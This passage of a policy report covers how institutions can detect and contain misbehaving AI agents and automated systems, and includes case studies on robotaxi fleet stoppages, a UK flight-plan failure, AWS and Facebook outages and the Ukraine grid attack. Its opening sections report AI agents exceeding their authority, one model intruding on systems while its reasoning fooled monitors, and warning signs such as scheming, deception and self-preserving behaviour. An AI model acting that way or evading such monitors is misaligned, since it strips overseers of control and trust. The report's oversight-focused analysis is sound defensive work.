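The incidents are unlikely to have been a publicity stunt by the developers. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators suspected one, but outsiders with no reason to flatter the companies confirmed important details. GitHub, which hosted the software project, agreed that the agents' activity had broken its terms, and the Philadelphia police publicly called the delay in reporting the tip "unacceptable". The developers paused some of their work after the incidents, and the White House told AI companies to notify affected parties.

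Most of these agents exceeded their authority when no one had ordered them to stop. AISI's agents did stop when staff terminated the runs. So although the incidents are good evidence that agents exceed their authority, they are weak evidence that agents would defeat a properly connected off switch.

### Records that the agent cannot write

People contained AISI's incident within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The police tip went unnoticed at Anthropic for 72 days. Organisations that build and test AI were slow to discover what their agents had done, and a logistics office will probably take longer unless it prepares.

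An institution should start with logs that do not depend on the agent. Eurasia Review recommends records from the systems that grant permissions, carry out actions and register their effects, all protected from the supervised AI. In the logistics office, the account service records what the agent may do, the stock database records what it changed, and the depot gate log records which lorries arrived. If the agent's daily summary differs from the gate log, staff should rely on the log.

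The agent's own reasoning is a less reliable record. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Anthropic tested monitors that read this text for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat everything as a simulation. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this incident and the others. But Anthropic already knew what to look for, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch something new.

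### Confirming that an order took effect

After a screen shows that a suspension order was acknowledged, staff should check the account service to see which permissions the agent and its helper agents still hold. They should try a harmless change through each of the agent's accounts to see whether the database rejects it. They should then look for changes dated after the order and call one or two depots.

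The office should practise this and record how long it takes. Eurasia Review warns against reporting only the average, since it can hide occasional delays that exceed a critical deadline. Suppose eleven services revoke the agent's access in ten seconds and a twelfth takes half an hour. The average is under three minutes, but the agent could send a convoy to the wrong port during that half hour.

An accurate log may not reveal a bad plan, so the office also needs a second source to compare with the agent's decisions. A planner could route twenty shipments a week by hand, using counts that depots make themselves. A second AI system would be cheaper and could check every shipment, as long as it did not read the same stock database as the agent.

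### Seven warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology proposes watching for seven kinds of behaviour. It borrowed the method from military intelligence, where analysts list what an enemy would do before an attack and then look for evidence of it. The logistics examples below are illustrations.

- Scheming: the system covertly pursues a misaligned goal while appearing to comply. Its routes follow the rules only in the weeks when auditors sample them.
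- Manipulation: it exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight. Its most unusual requests always go to the newest night clerk.
- Deception: it creates false beliefs through misstatement or omission. Its summaries leave out cancelled deliveries.
- Self-preserving behaviour: it avoids shutdown, correction or replacement. It restarts after staff suspend it.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: it obtains access or other resources beyond its limits. New accounts appear that nobody requested.
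- Goal misgeneralisation: it competently pursues the wrong goal, which happened to give good results in training. It meets its punctuality target by leaving out remote depots.
- Model and behaviour drift: its reliability or compliance gradually declines. Planners have to correct it more often each month.

Unauthorised resource acquisition is the most practical sign to monitor, because unexpected connections and permission requests show up in ordinary security logs. Scheming is the hardest, because staff would have to show that the system has a goal and is trying to hide it. Every sign also has innocent explanations. The night clerk may work the busiest shift, and the IT department may have set the agent to restart after any crash.

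The institute combines the signs into warning levels from 0 to 5, but the levels are hard to apply. The database deletion was an isolated incident in a working product, which suggests level 2. But the institute also found three signs in the incident (deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming). It lists three signs in a single case under level 4, along with concealment and measurable harm. An institution that tied its response to these levels could therefore justify either a memo or an emergency response to the same incident. It would do better to tie responses to specific events, such as any change made through a suspended account.

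### False alarms

Serious departures are rare, so even a good monitor will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the logistics agent makes 20,000 changes a day and one in 100,000 is unauthorised. A monitor that catches 99% of unauthorised changes and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones will raise about 200 false alarms a day and one true alarm every five days. Staff would soon stop reading them. Anthropic faced a similar problem of scale when it searched 481 million transcripts for further incidents. Its first scan, which looked only for signs of internet access, passed 9.2 million to Claude for a second scan, which found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

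The office can reduce the problem by setting alarms for events that should never happen, such as a change made through a suspended account. The change may come from a job already in transit when the order arrived, but such events will be rare enough for someone to check each one. Broader measures, such as unusual routes, are better suited to a weekly review.

Institutions need a separate rule for missing evidence. Eurasia Review distinguishes three findings: the system exceeded its authority, an intervention failed to contain it in time, or the records are too poor to tell. It argues that in consequential work the third should lead to a proportionate cut in permissions, because the organisation ought to show that the system's authority is still justified. This is sensible for a system that moves ammunition, but cutting permissions whenever a log is missing would cause more disruption than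 it prevented for a system that orders stationery.

### Whether motive matters

Finding out why an agent disobeyed is slow even for its developer, which is a problem for an institution that wants an explanation before acting because stopping the agent may halt useful work. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

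Anthropic changed its mind after re-running the models from points within the incidents with edited evidence. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 carried on despite stronger signs that its targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model, which had originally stopped unprompted, kept attacking in most of the re-runs, so it may have stopped by chance the first time. Even Anthropic, which built the models, took about six weeks to find out that all three had made similar mistakes for different reasons. Its examination of Mythos 5's internal workings still only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements might not match its internal state.

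An institution that rents a model cannot do most of this, but it does not need to before containing the system. Withdrawing the agent's accounts works whatever the cause of the behavior, even if an intruder has stolen the agent's credentials, a case that would look much the same to the operator.

The strongest reason to wait is that stopping the agent can also be dangerous, for instance if it is the only thing keeping a hospital supplied. That danger justifies a narrower measure, such as freezing new changes while existing deliveries continue, but not letting the agent keep its full authority while specialists debate what it intended.

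Once the agent has stopped, the cause of its behavior becomes important. A broken button is one office's problem. If the cause is a tendency in the model, it affects every customer who uses that model, and the office should quickly warn the provider and other users. If neither the office nor the provider can establish the cause, the agent should return to use with fewer permissions or not at all.

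## Transport: driverless fleets and automated traffic systems that stop together

Containing a software agent usually means making it stop, but a vehicle that stops in the wrong place becomes an obstacle, and hundreds of vehicles running the same software may all stop for the same reason. Driverless taxis stopped this way in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026. In August 2023, a similar failure halted the software that processes flight plans for UK airspace.

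None of these systems resisted orders. The San Francisco cars were waiting for permission to move, and the British software shut down as its designers intended. No published police or news report suggests that a car in Wuhan resisted an instruction.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. When the software can't determine whether a car can go, it may send a remote employee a request for confirmation, and the car waits until somebody answers.

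The city gave its own account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments as well. The two filings give this sequence:

| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | Some signals go dark, and cars cross them without notable trouble | Waymo |
| About 2.20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
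| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities are losing power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual volume, and replies slow down | Waymo |
| 5.28 pm | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance; they call again at 5.55 pm | SFMTA |
| About 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall the cars | Waymo |
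| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of stalled cars than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Some news reports, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), described these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure is a count of stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the fleet successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

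The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A blocked ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Stalled Waymo cars held up public transport in seven of the incidents, once for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA says its figures are undercounts because staff put their normal duties first, but it concedes that nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

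The accounts are not fully consistent. Waymo reports no notable trouble at dark signals in the early hours, yet one of its cars was in the firefighters' way by about 2.20 pm. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city recorded at least four such incidents. The most important missing figure is how long the stops lasted, because a two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop count equally towards the total of 1,593. Waymo initially claimed that even the number of stops was confidential. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo declined at a city hearing in March 2026 to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

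### Why requests outran staff

Waymo told the same hearing that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, KQED reported. That may be enough when cars in different cities need help one at a time. But in a blackout every car in a district needs help at once, a common-mode failure that the remote team was not staffed to handle.

Waymo has not published the rate at which requests arrived, but illustrative figures show how quickly such a queue can grow. If 30 requests arrive each minute and staff clear 20, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to clear. After an hour, 600 are waiting and the delay is 30 minutes. Staff still clear 20 requests a minute, so a manager who watched only their output would not see a problem.

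Expanding the team by half at that point, so that it could clear 30 requests a minute, would only stop the backlog from growing. There would still be 600 cars waiting, and each new request would take 20 minutes. If the company instead prevented all new requests, the original team would clear the backlog in half an hour. Preventing them after the first ten minutes would be better still, because the same team would need only five minutes to catch up.

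In a real fleet, unlike in this example, requests should arrive more slowly as more cars stall, because a waiting car has already sent its request, and the queue cannot be larger than the fleet. But stalled cars also create problems for the cars behind them. Mission Local (2025) reported groups of up to five Waymo cars stalled together. Smith, a legal scholar, points out in the commentary *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that when cars block one another, staff may have to release them in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's software treats each car separately. Smith also speculates that poor sorting of requests could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Waymo has confirmed the backlog but not this part of the explanation.

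Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That fairly describes the staffing problem, but Waymo had also chosen to let a car stand at a junction while it waited for an answer, so slow replies led to blocked streets.

### What Waymo and California changed

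Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also tell the whole fleet that a region has lost power. The company's product director said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This repair is sensible because halving the requests to 15 a minute would prevent a backlog in the queue example.

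The change also removes a safety check. Waymo had introduced the confirmations out of caution, and its cars will now cross more dark junctions without them. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest this is reasonable, though Waymo has not said how many involved a remote employee. The change applies only to blackouts. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake.

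California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also declare a zone off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. They implement a 2024 law and were not a response to the blackout, but they cover two of its worst problems. Even under these rules, an employee who answers at once may still be unable to move the car, and a car hemmed in by other stalled cars cannot leave a zone in two minutes.

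The DMV can also now restrict a fleet's size, area, hours or the weather in which it operates. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a June hearing, reported that the DMV had only ever taken action against two companies. Waymo was not one of them, so the blackout had not led to a DMV penalty by then.

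Under the new reporting rule, companies must report a stopped car as a "vehicle immobilization" only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. More than 96% of the stops Waymo logged during the blackout ended with the car driving on by itself, so they would not have to be reported under this rule, however long they lasted. Waymo reports stops of two minutes or more to the Public Utilities Commission, but it claims confidentiality for that data, and the city cannot see it. San Francisco has asked regulators to release the number, length and location of such stops. The city also wants companies to prepare emergency plans that expand as their fleets grow, and to test them in exercises with local agencies.

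### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan, although there had been no blackout. Police began to receive reports at 8.57 pm that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer quoted by GDN Online said at least 100 had stopped. Their doors could open, but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. Police and company staff went to the scene, and police reported no injuries.

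The police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure". Apollo Go's customer service staff blamed network abnormalities, according to EVMagz. Industry analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) thought that a communications or software fault had triggered a "safe stop" whose designers may not have allowed for so many cars stopping at once. If they are right, the fleet failed even though each car did roughly what its designers wanted. As of 24 July, neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause.

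Accounts of the regulatory response also rely partly on unofficial reports. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reported in late April that the authorities had stopped issuing permits and that Baidu's Wuhan service was suspended during an investigation. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* reported that the freeze prevented every robotaxi company in China from expanding its fleet, starting new trials or entering new cities, but noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

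The freeze has since begun to lift. In July, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), another Bloomberg story carried by The Star, reported that regulators had completed an industry-wide review in late June and that some cities were gradually issuing permits again. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Since early July, Wuhan residents had also been posting videos of Baidu's cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers inside.

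Freezing permits for the whole industry makes sense while regulators do not know whether other fleets share the fault. Once they do know, publishing the cause would let companies and cities elsewhere look for the same weakness. Waymo's account of its blackout has gaps, but it is detailed enough for another operator to consider whether its own remote staff could cope with a similar event. The Wuhan statements do not even establish whether the cars lost contact with a remote service or had a fault in their own software, and those problems need different repairs.

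### The UK flight-plan failure

The British case involved conventional software, not AI, but investigators have explained it far more fully. Airlines file a plan for each flight, and a system at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, extracts the part of the route that crosses UK airspace and passes it to controllers. This system stopped on 28 August 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traced the failure to a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

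The software searched for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It chose Deauville in France because Deauville's code, DVL, appeared in the airline's original plan. In that plan, however, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain. The resulting route left UK airspace before entering it, so the software disconnected itself to avoid passing corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, read the same plan, reached the same result and disconnected itself too, about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

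The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, which protected it against a broken machine or a power cut. But it ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so a software error could disable both. NATS had specified that the system must handle duplicate codes, but the manufacturer missed the requirement while writing the program. The bad flight plan stayed at the front of the queue, so whenever engineers reconnected the system, it read the plan and shut down again. The engineers did not call the manufacturer for more than four hours. The manufacturer estimated that its staff then found a solution within 30 minutes.

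Without the automatic system, staff could process about 60 flight plans an hour, compared with the usual 800 or so at busy times. The main control centre had only seven terminals for manual entry, because staff normally used them just to correct the few plans that the software rejected. Like Waymo's remote operators, manual entry was a fallback for isolated problems.

The review considered whether NATS should have a much larger manual fallback. NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff could provide 80% of the automatic system's capacity during the busiest seven months, at a cost of £10.75 million a year, but warned that manual entry on this scale would introduce too many errors. The review accepted that the expense was not justified. It put the total cost of the failure at roughly £75 million to £100 million, so the extra staff would have had to prevent a failure of that size every seven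 to nine years to pay for themselves. The software had already processed more than 15 million flight plans without encountering this combination of circumstances. A backup that did not fail on the same flight plan would have been more useful, although NATS said that developing and checking different software was expensive.

Staff could not process flight plans any faster, so traffic managers limited UK airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11 am, 60 from 12.20 pm and 30 from 1 pm. They lifted the last restrictions just after 6 pm. The failure disrupted travel for more than 700,000 people, but the review found no reported safety incident resulting directly from it. Waymo could similarly stop taking passengers and bring its cars in, and it did so about 55 minutes after requests began to surge.

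San Francisco did not depend on Waymo the way UK airspace depended on its flight-plan software. When Waymo suspended its service, passengers had to find another way home, but the city's transport kept running as well as the blackout allowed. The cars disrupted the city mainly by blocking traffic. This could change if many residents gave up their own cars and then had to evacuate, and Smith wants emergency planners to prepare for such mass dependence.

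### When stopping is unsafe

Traffic managers could delay flights safely because most of the aircraft were still on the ground. An aircraft in the air cannot stop and wait, so staff used the little they could do by hand mainly to keep information about airborne flights up to date. A car can stop almost anywhere, which makes stopping seem the natural response to any doubt. When a self-driving car cannot finish its trip, it should reach a stable state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard, and that a car should fail to meet it if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

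A hundred driverless cars that stop together can close a district to ambulances. An engineer who tests one car at a time may still conclude that stopping is safe, because a single car stopped in a quiet street does little harm. Stopped cars can also become hard to recover. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours.

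Switching off the driving software can be worse than leaving it on. In 2021, a rounding error shut down the software in a moving Pony.ai test car, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds, according to the California State Assembly briefing. Moving again after a stop can also be dangerous. In 2023, a driverless Cruise car stopped after hitting a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path, then started moving again and dragged the person 20 feet.

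Waymo's cars have caused problems in floods both by continuing and by stopping. The company recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May 2026 after some drove into flooded roads in Texas. In November, Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described cars blocking flooded streets, apparently because they could not or would not drive through the water. The company withdrew its cars from 4 am on 23 November, before the next storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The best time to stop a fleet is while the cars can still reach their depots, but this requires a forecast, which operators would not have for a substation fire.

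A city therefore needs to distinguish between suspending a robotaxi service and clearing the streets. In San Francisco, reports of stalled cars peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. A kill switch that halted every car in place would have made matters worse, and might have caused a scene much like the one in Wuhan. An order to stop a fleet should specify where the cars go, for example through the junction and into the nearest space that keeps the lane clear. The operator also needs enough people to move the cars that cannot get there.

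An incident in November 2026 came closer to resisting instruction than any of the three main cases. According to *איבדו שליטה*, a report on the Israeli news site ynet, a Waymo car on a San Francisco freeway tried to pass two police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic to protect a maintenance crew. The day before, three Waymo cars had entered a closed work zone. The DMV barred the company from running driverless cars on California's freeways until it could show that they recognised work zones, road closures and emergency vehicles. If the police manoeuvre counts as an order, the car did not obey it, but the DMV's demand suggests that the car failed to recognise what the police were doing. The right fix for that would be better recognition. More remote staff would have helped little, because a car that does not recognise a problem will not request help with it.

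Remote help also requires a working connection. Smith notes that if the San Francisco blackout had taken down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received any assistance. Presumably, neither Waymo's new blackout warning nor an order to leave the street would have reached them.

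## Communications, power and water: failures that spread between networks

A robotaxi that loses its connection cannot request help. Companies that run power grids, telephone networks and cloud services can face a similar problem, because the tools for repairing a network may need that network to work. These companies also depend on one another. A mobile mast needs electricity, and an electricity company needs telephones to direct its repair crews.

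Three failures illustrate how trouble spreads. Conventional automation caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2025, a mistaken maintenance command caused one at Facebook in 2021, and human intruders carried out a cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid in 2015. There is no sign that AI played a part in any of them, but utilities are adding AI to the same kinds of control system, where it will have the same dependencies.

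### Advice, forecasts and direct control

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or moves physical things, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. An official description of how AI fits into it appears in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. They sort AI uses by how close they are to the machinery:

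| Place in the system | Examples of AI use | Advice or control |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for one machine or process | Small models detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state | Can include direct control |
| Supervisory system for one process | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | Advice |
| Supervisory system for a whole site | Models predict when equipment needs maintenance and recommend actions | Forecasts and advice |
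| Business network | Language models and AI agents improve workflows; other models look for threats in the data | Mostly advice |

Most of these uses produce output that a person can ignore. But CISA's guidance lists potential uses alongside established ones and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how many electricity or water companies let AI control anything. Mobile operators' use of machine learning to adjust radio equipment is closer to direct control. In cloud hosting, conventional automation already directly controls essential functions, as the AWS outage showed.

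A utility may also acquire AI without intending to. CISA reports that equipment vendors increasingly build AI into their devices, for example to predict changes in a grid's frequency, and that some of these devices may need an internet connection to work. A substation that used to run on its own could then depend on an outside network.

### Tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why some systems turn small faults into large ones. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes. A failure therefore reaches the next part before people can intervene. Perrow thought the danger was greatest when the system was also complex enough for its parts to interact in ways nobody had foreseen, because operators must then work out what is happening in the little time they have.

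A town with a day's supply in its water tower is loosely coupled to its pumps. If the pumps fail overnight, engineers can repair them before anyone's tap runs dry. A town that pumps water straight into the pipes loses pressure almost as soon as its pumps fail. If the first town lets an AI system control its pumps, the system might learn to run the tower nearly empty before refilling it when electricity is cheap. This would lower the water bill but leave engineers less time for repairs.

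AI can also couple systems more tightly by removing the delay while a person reads one system's output and enters it into another. CISA lists cascading failure from tighter coupling among the possible effects of unreliable AI. In *SoK*, a review by researchers at Australia's national science agency, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out that shared models and data can carry a failure between organisations with no physical connection.

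### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS rents computing power and storage to other organisations. One of its services, DynamoDB, is a database that many customers and other AWS services use. Their software finds it through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS updates them automatically.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this automation failed in its Northern Virginia region. A program called the Planner regularly produced a new plan, which listed the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, ran independently in separate locations and put the plans into effect. On the night of 19 October, two of the Enactors collided:

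1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the plan in force, but then met unusually long delays as it updated the records.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the latest.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It did not check the plan's age again.
4. The second Enactor then ran its usual clean-up, which deleted very old plans, including the one that had just come into force.

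The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented all three Enactors from applying another plan, so staff had to repair the records by hand. AWS ran three copies of the Enactor so that the system would keep working if any one of them stopped, but this did not protect it against two working Enactors changing the same record in the wrong order.

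| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11.48 pm | DynamoDB's address disappears |
| 12.38 am | Engineers identify the DNS records as the source |
| 2.25 am | Engineers finish restoring the records |
| 4.14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the system that manages AWS's physical servers |
| 5.28 am | Customers can start some new virtual servers again, but network settings soon fall behind |
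| 6.52 am | Monitoring detects a fault in the checks on load balancers, which spread traffic across servers |
| 9.36 am | Engineers disable automatic failover for the load balancers |
| 2.20 pm | The main disruption ends |

The original fault lasted less than three hours, but recovery took nearly twelve more. The system that manages physical servers has to check each one every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it, and those checks depended on DynamoDB. During the outage, the leases began to expire. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that its attempts timed out and went back in the queue. Almost no work got done, whereas Waymo's remote staff had kept clearing requests during their backlog. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers tried several remedies before limiting new work and restarting the system.

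The load balancers then failed because of a safety feature. Automatic checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment repeatedly failed a check, was taken out of service, passed the next check and was put back. The extra work overloaded the checking system, which triggered an automatic failover that removed more working capacity. Once engineers disabled the failover, all the healthy capacity returned and the connection errors stopped. They switched it back on at 2.09 pm. After the outage, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the original fault.

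AWS attributes these failures to conventional automation and does not mention AI. The address software was faulty but not unpredictable, and engineers located the problem in 50 minutes. Locating a fault in a learned model might take much longer, and CISA lists longer recovery as one consequence of AI whose decisions are hard to explain.

Customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. But customers in every region lost one way of signing in to Redshift, another AWS database service, for over an hour because that method relied on a component in Virginia.

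AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned, but a subsystem that held account information returned invalid responses, which blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases. AWS had designed the centre to bypass this subsystem if it did not respond, but had not allowed for invalid responses. Institutions can easily make the same mistake with AI if they prepare only for the system becoming unavailable and not for it continuing to run with faulty output.

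AWS is adding limits to its automation. One will restrict how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, which is itself a safety feature. Another will slow incoming work based on the length of the queue.

### From a cloud outage to emergency calls

The outage also reached the telephone. Companies use a service called Amazon Connect to run their call centres, and during the outage callers heard busy tones, error messages or silence. Some call-centre staff couldn't sign in. A hypothetical electricity company shows how a failure like this could travel further:

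1. The company runs its telephone lines and its crew-scheduling software in one cloud region, which fails. The lights stay on because the substations have local controllers.
2. A storm brings down a power line. Customers cannot get through to report it, so the company does not know exactly which streets are dark.
3. Crews receive no job lists, and a two-hour repair takes eight hours.
4. After four hours, the backup batteries at the area's mobile masts run out. Card terminals lose their connection, so shops can take only cash, and residents cannot call an ambulance from their mobiles.
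5. The repair crews use the same mobile network, so their work slows down further.

Only the loss of the call centre comes from AWS's account. The rest is invented, and it requires a storm to coincide with the cloud outage, which is unlikely in any given week. But the example shows where such a chain of failures could be interrupted. The failure spreads quickly through the software, but the batteries take four hours to run out. With twelve hours of charge, the masts would have kept running past the original eight-hour repair estimate. Radios and printed maps would have helped the crews even earlier.

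If the company used an AI agent to schedule its crews, the agent would probably run in a cloud region too. If both services ran in the same region, an outage there would cut the company off from its customers' reports and its means of acting on them at the same time. The company could find this common-mode failure in advance by asking each supplier where its service runs.

### Repair tools that need the failed network

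In step 5, the crews needed the mobile network to restore the power it ran on. The same kind of circular dependence made Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 unusually hard to repair. Facebook (2021) traced the outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the private network that connects its data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's capacity disconnected all the data centres. An audit tool should have blocked the command but failed because of a bug.

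Facebook's smaller sites help people's devices find its servers. Each site is set to withdraw its address from the internet if it cannot reach the data centres, since this usually indicates a bad connection at that site. But when the backbone went down, every site withdrew its address at once. The company's DNS servers still worked, but nobody outside could reach them. *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, an analysis by the network company Cloudflare, compared the effect to somebody pulling out the data centres' cables all at once.

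Engineers normally connected to the data centres over the network that had failed. Their separate emergency connection was down too, and the loss of DNS had disabled many of their diagnostic tools. Facebook therefore sent people to the data centres, where physical security delayed their entry and the routers were difficult to modify even with physical access.

Facebook's account does not confirm the popular story that staff were locked out because their electronic badges needed the network. It mentions only the time needed to follow its security procedures. Krebs on Security (2021) relayed a New York Times reporter's tweet that employees had described failing badges. In NANOG's *Disaster Recovery Process*, a discussion among network engineers, one participant cautioned that the press had filtered the story and that it seemed to have grown. Another had suggested keeping physical keys to controlled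 rooms somewhere staff can reach when the electronic locks fail, which is good advice whether or not the badges failed.

Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and Facebook feared that turning everything back on at once after restoring the backbone could overload equipment or cause new crashes. Staff increased the load gradually. They credited earlier drills in which they had taken a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, although they had never practised losing the entire backbone.

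Facebook judged that better everyday security was worth slower recovery from a rare outage. That is reasonable for a social network, but an emergency telephone service might choose differently. Either way, the operator needs a way to reach its equipment that shares nothing with the main network, not even the power supply or the passwords. Anyone who cuts a network to contain an AI system needs the same. An operator that plans to use an AI assistant to diagnose network failures should find out whether the assistant can run without the network.

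### Manual control in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They had probably had access for more than six months, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The intruders used stolen passwords to take over the control software, locked operators out of their workstations and opened circuit breakers at the substations. The companies' workers could only watch, as Sobczak and Behr reported in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (2016).

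The number of substations lost is uncertain. SANS and E-ISAC give at least 27 but think the true total is higher. It must be, because they also report that one company alone lost 30. The *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a research programme on the security of industrial systems, gives more than 50.

The intruders also tried to delay the repair. They wiped computers and corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so recovering the workstations alone would not have restored remote control. They scheduled some backup power supplies to disconnect, and thousands of automated calls jammed at least one company's customer line.

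Human intruders did all this, so it is weak evidence of how an AI system would behave. But the operators faced a problem similar to an AI system that resists instruction, because the controls still worked but did not respond to their commands. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), which the US government published after interviewing Ukrainian staff, advises companies to prepare plans that assume the control system is actively working against safe operation. Such a plan would also be useful against a misbehaving AI controller, because a substation crew does not need to know who or what sent the bad command.

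The companies restored power by sending field staff to the substations to switch from automatic to manual mode and close the breakers by hand. SANS reported that this took three to six hours. According to E&E News, the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, and the crews knew where to drive and how to find the tripped breakers. Switching to manual mode first presumably also stopped the intruders from opening the breakers again, so the crews contained the system before they started their fallback.

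This success is only a limited model for other utilities. The attack affected a small share of Ukraine's electricity customers, and two months later the three companies were still operating under constraints. SANS warned that utilities with more automation might be unable to restore large parts of their networks this way. A company that had removed its manual controls, or had one crew for fifty substations, could not restore power in six hours.

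Closing a breaker is also a fairly simple task for a trained person. By contrast, UK air traffic staff could enter only a small fraction of the usual flight plans by hand, and no team could keep hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date that way. An institution should work out how much of a function its staff could perform by hand before it names "manual operation" as the fallback.

### The CISA guidance

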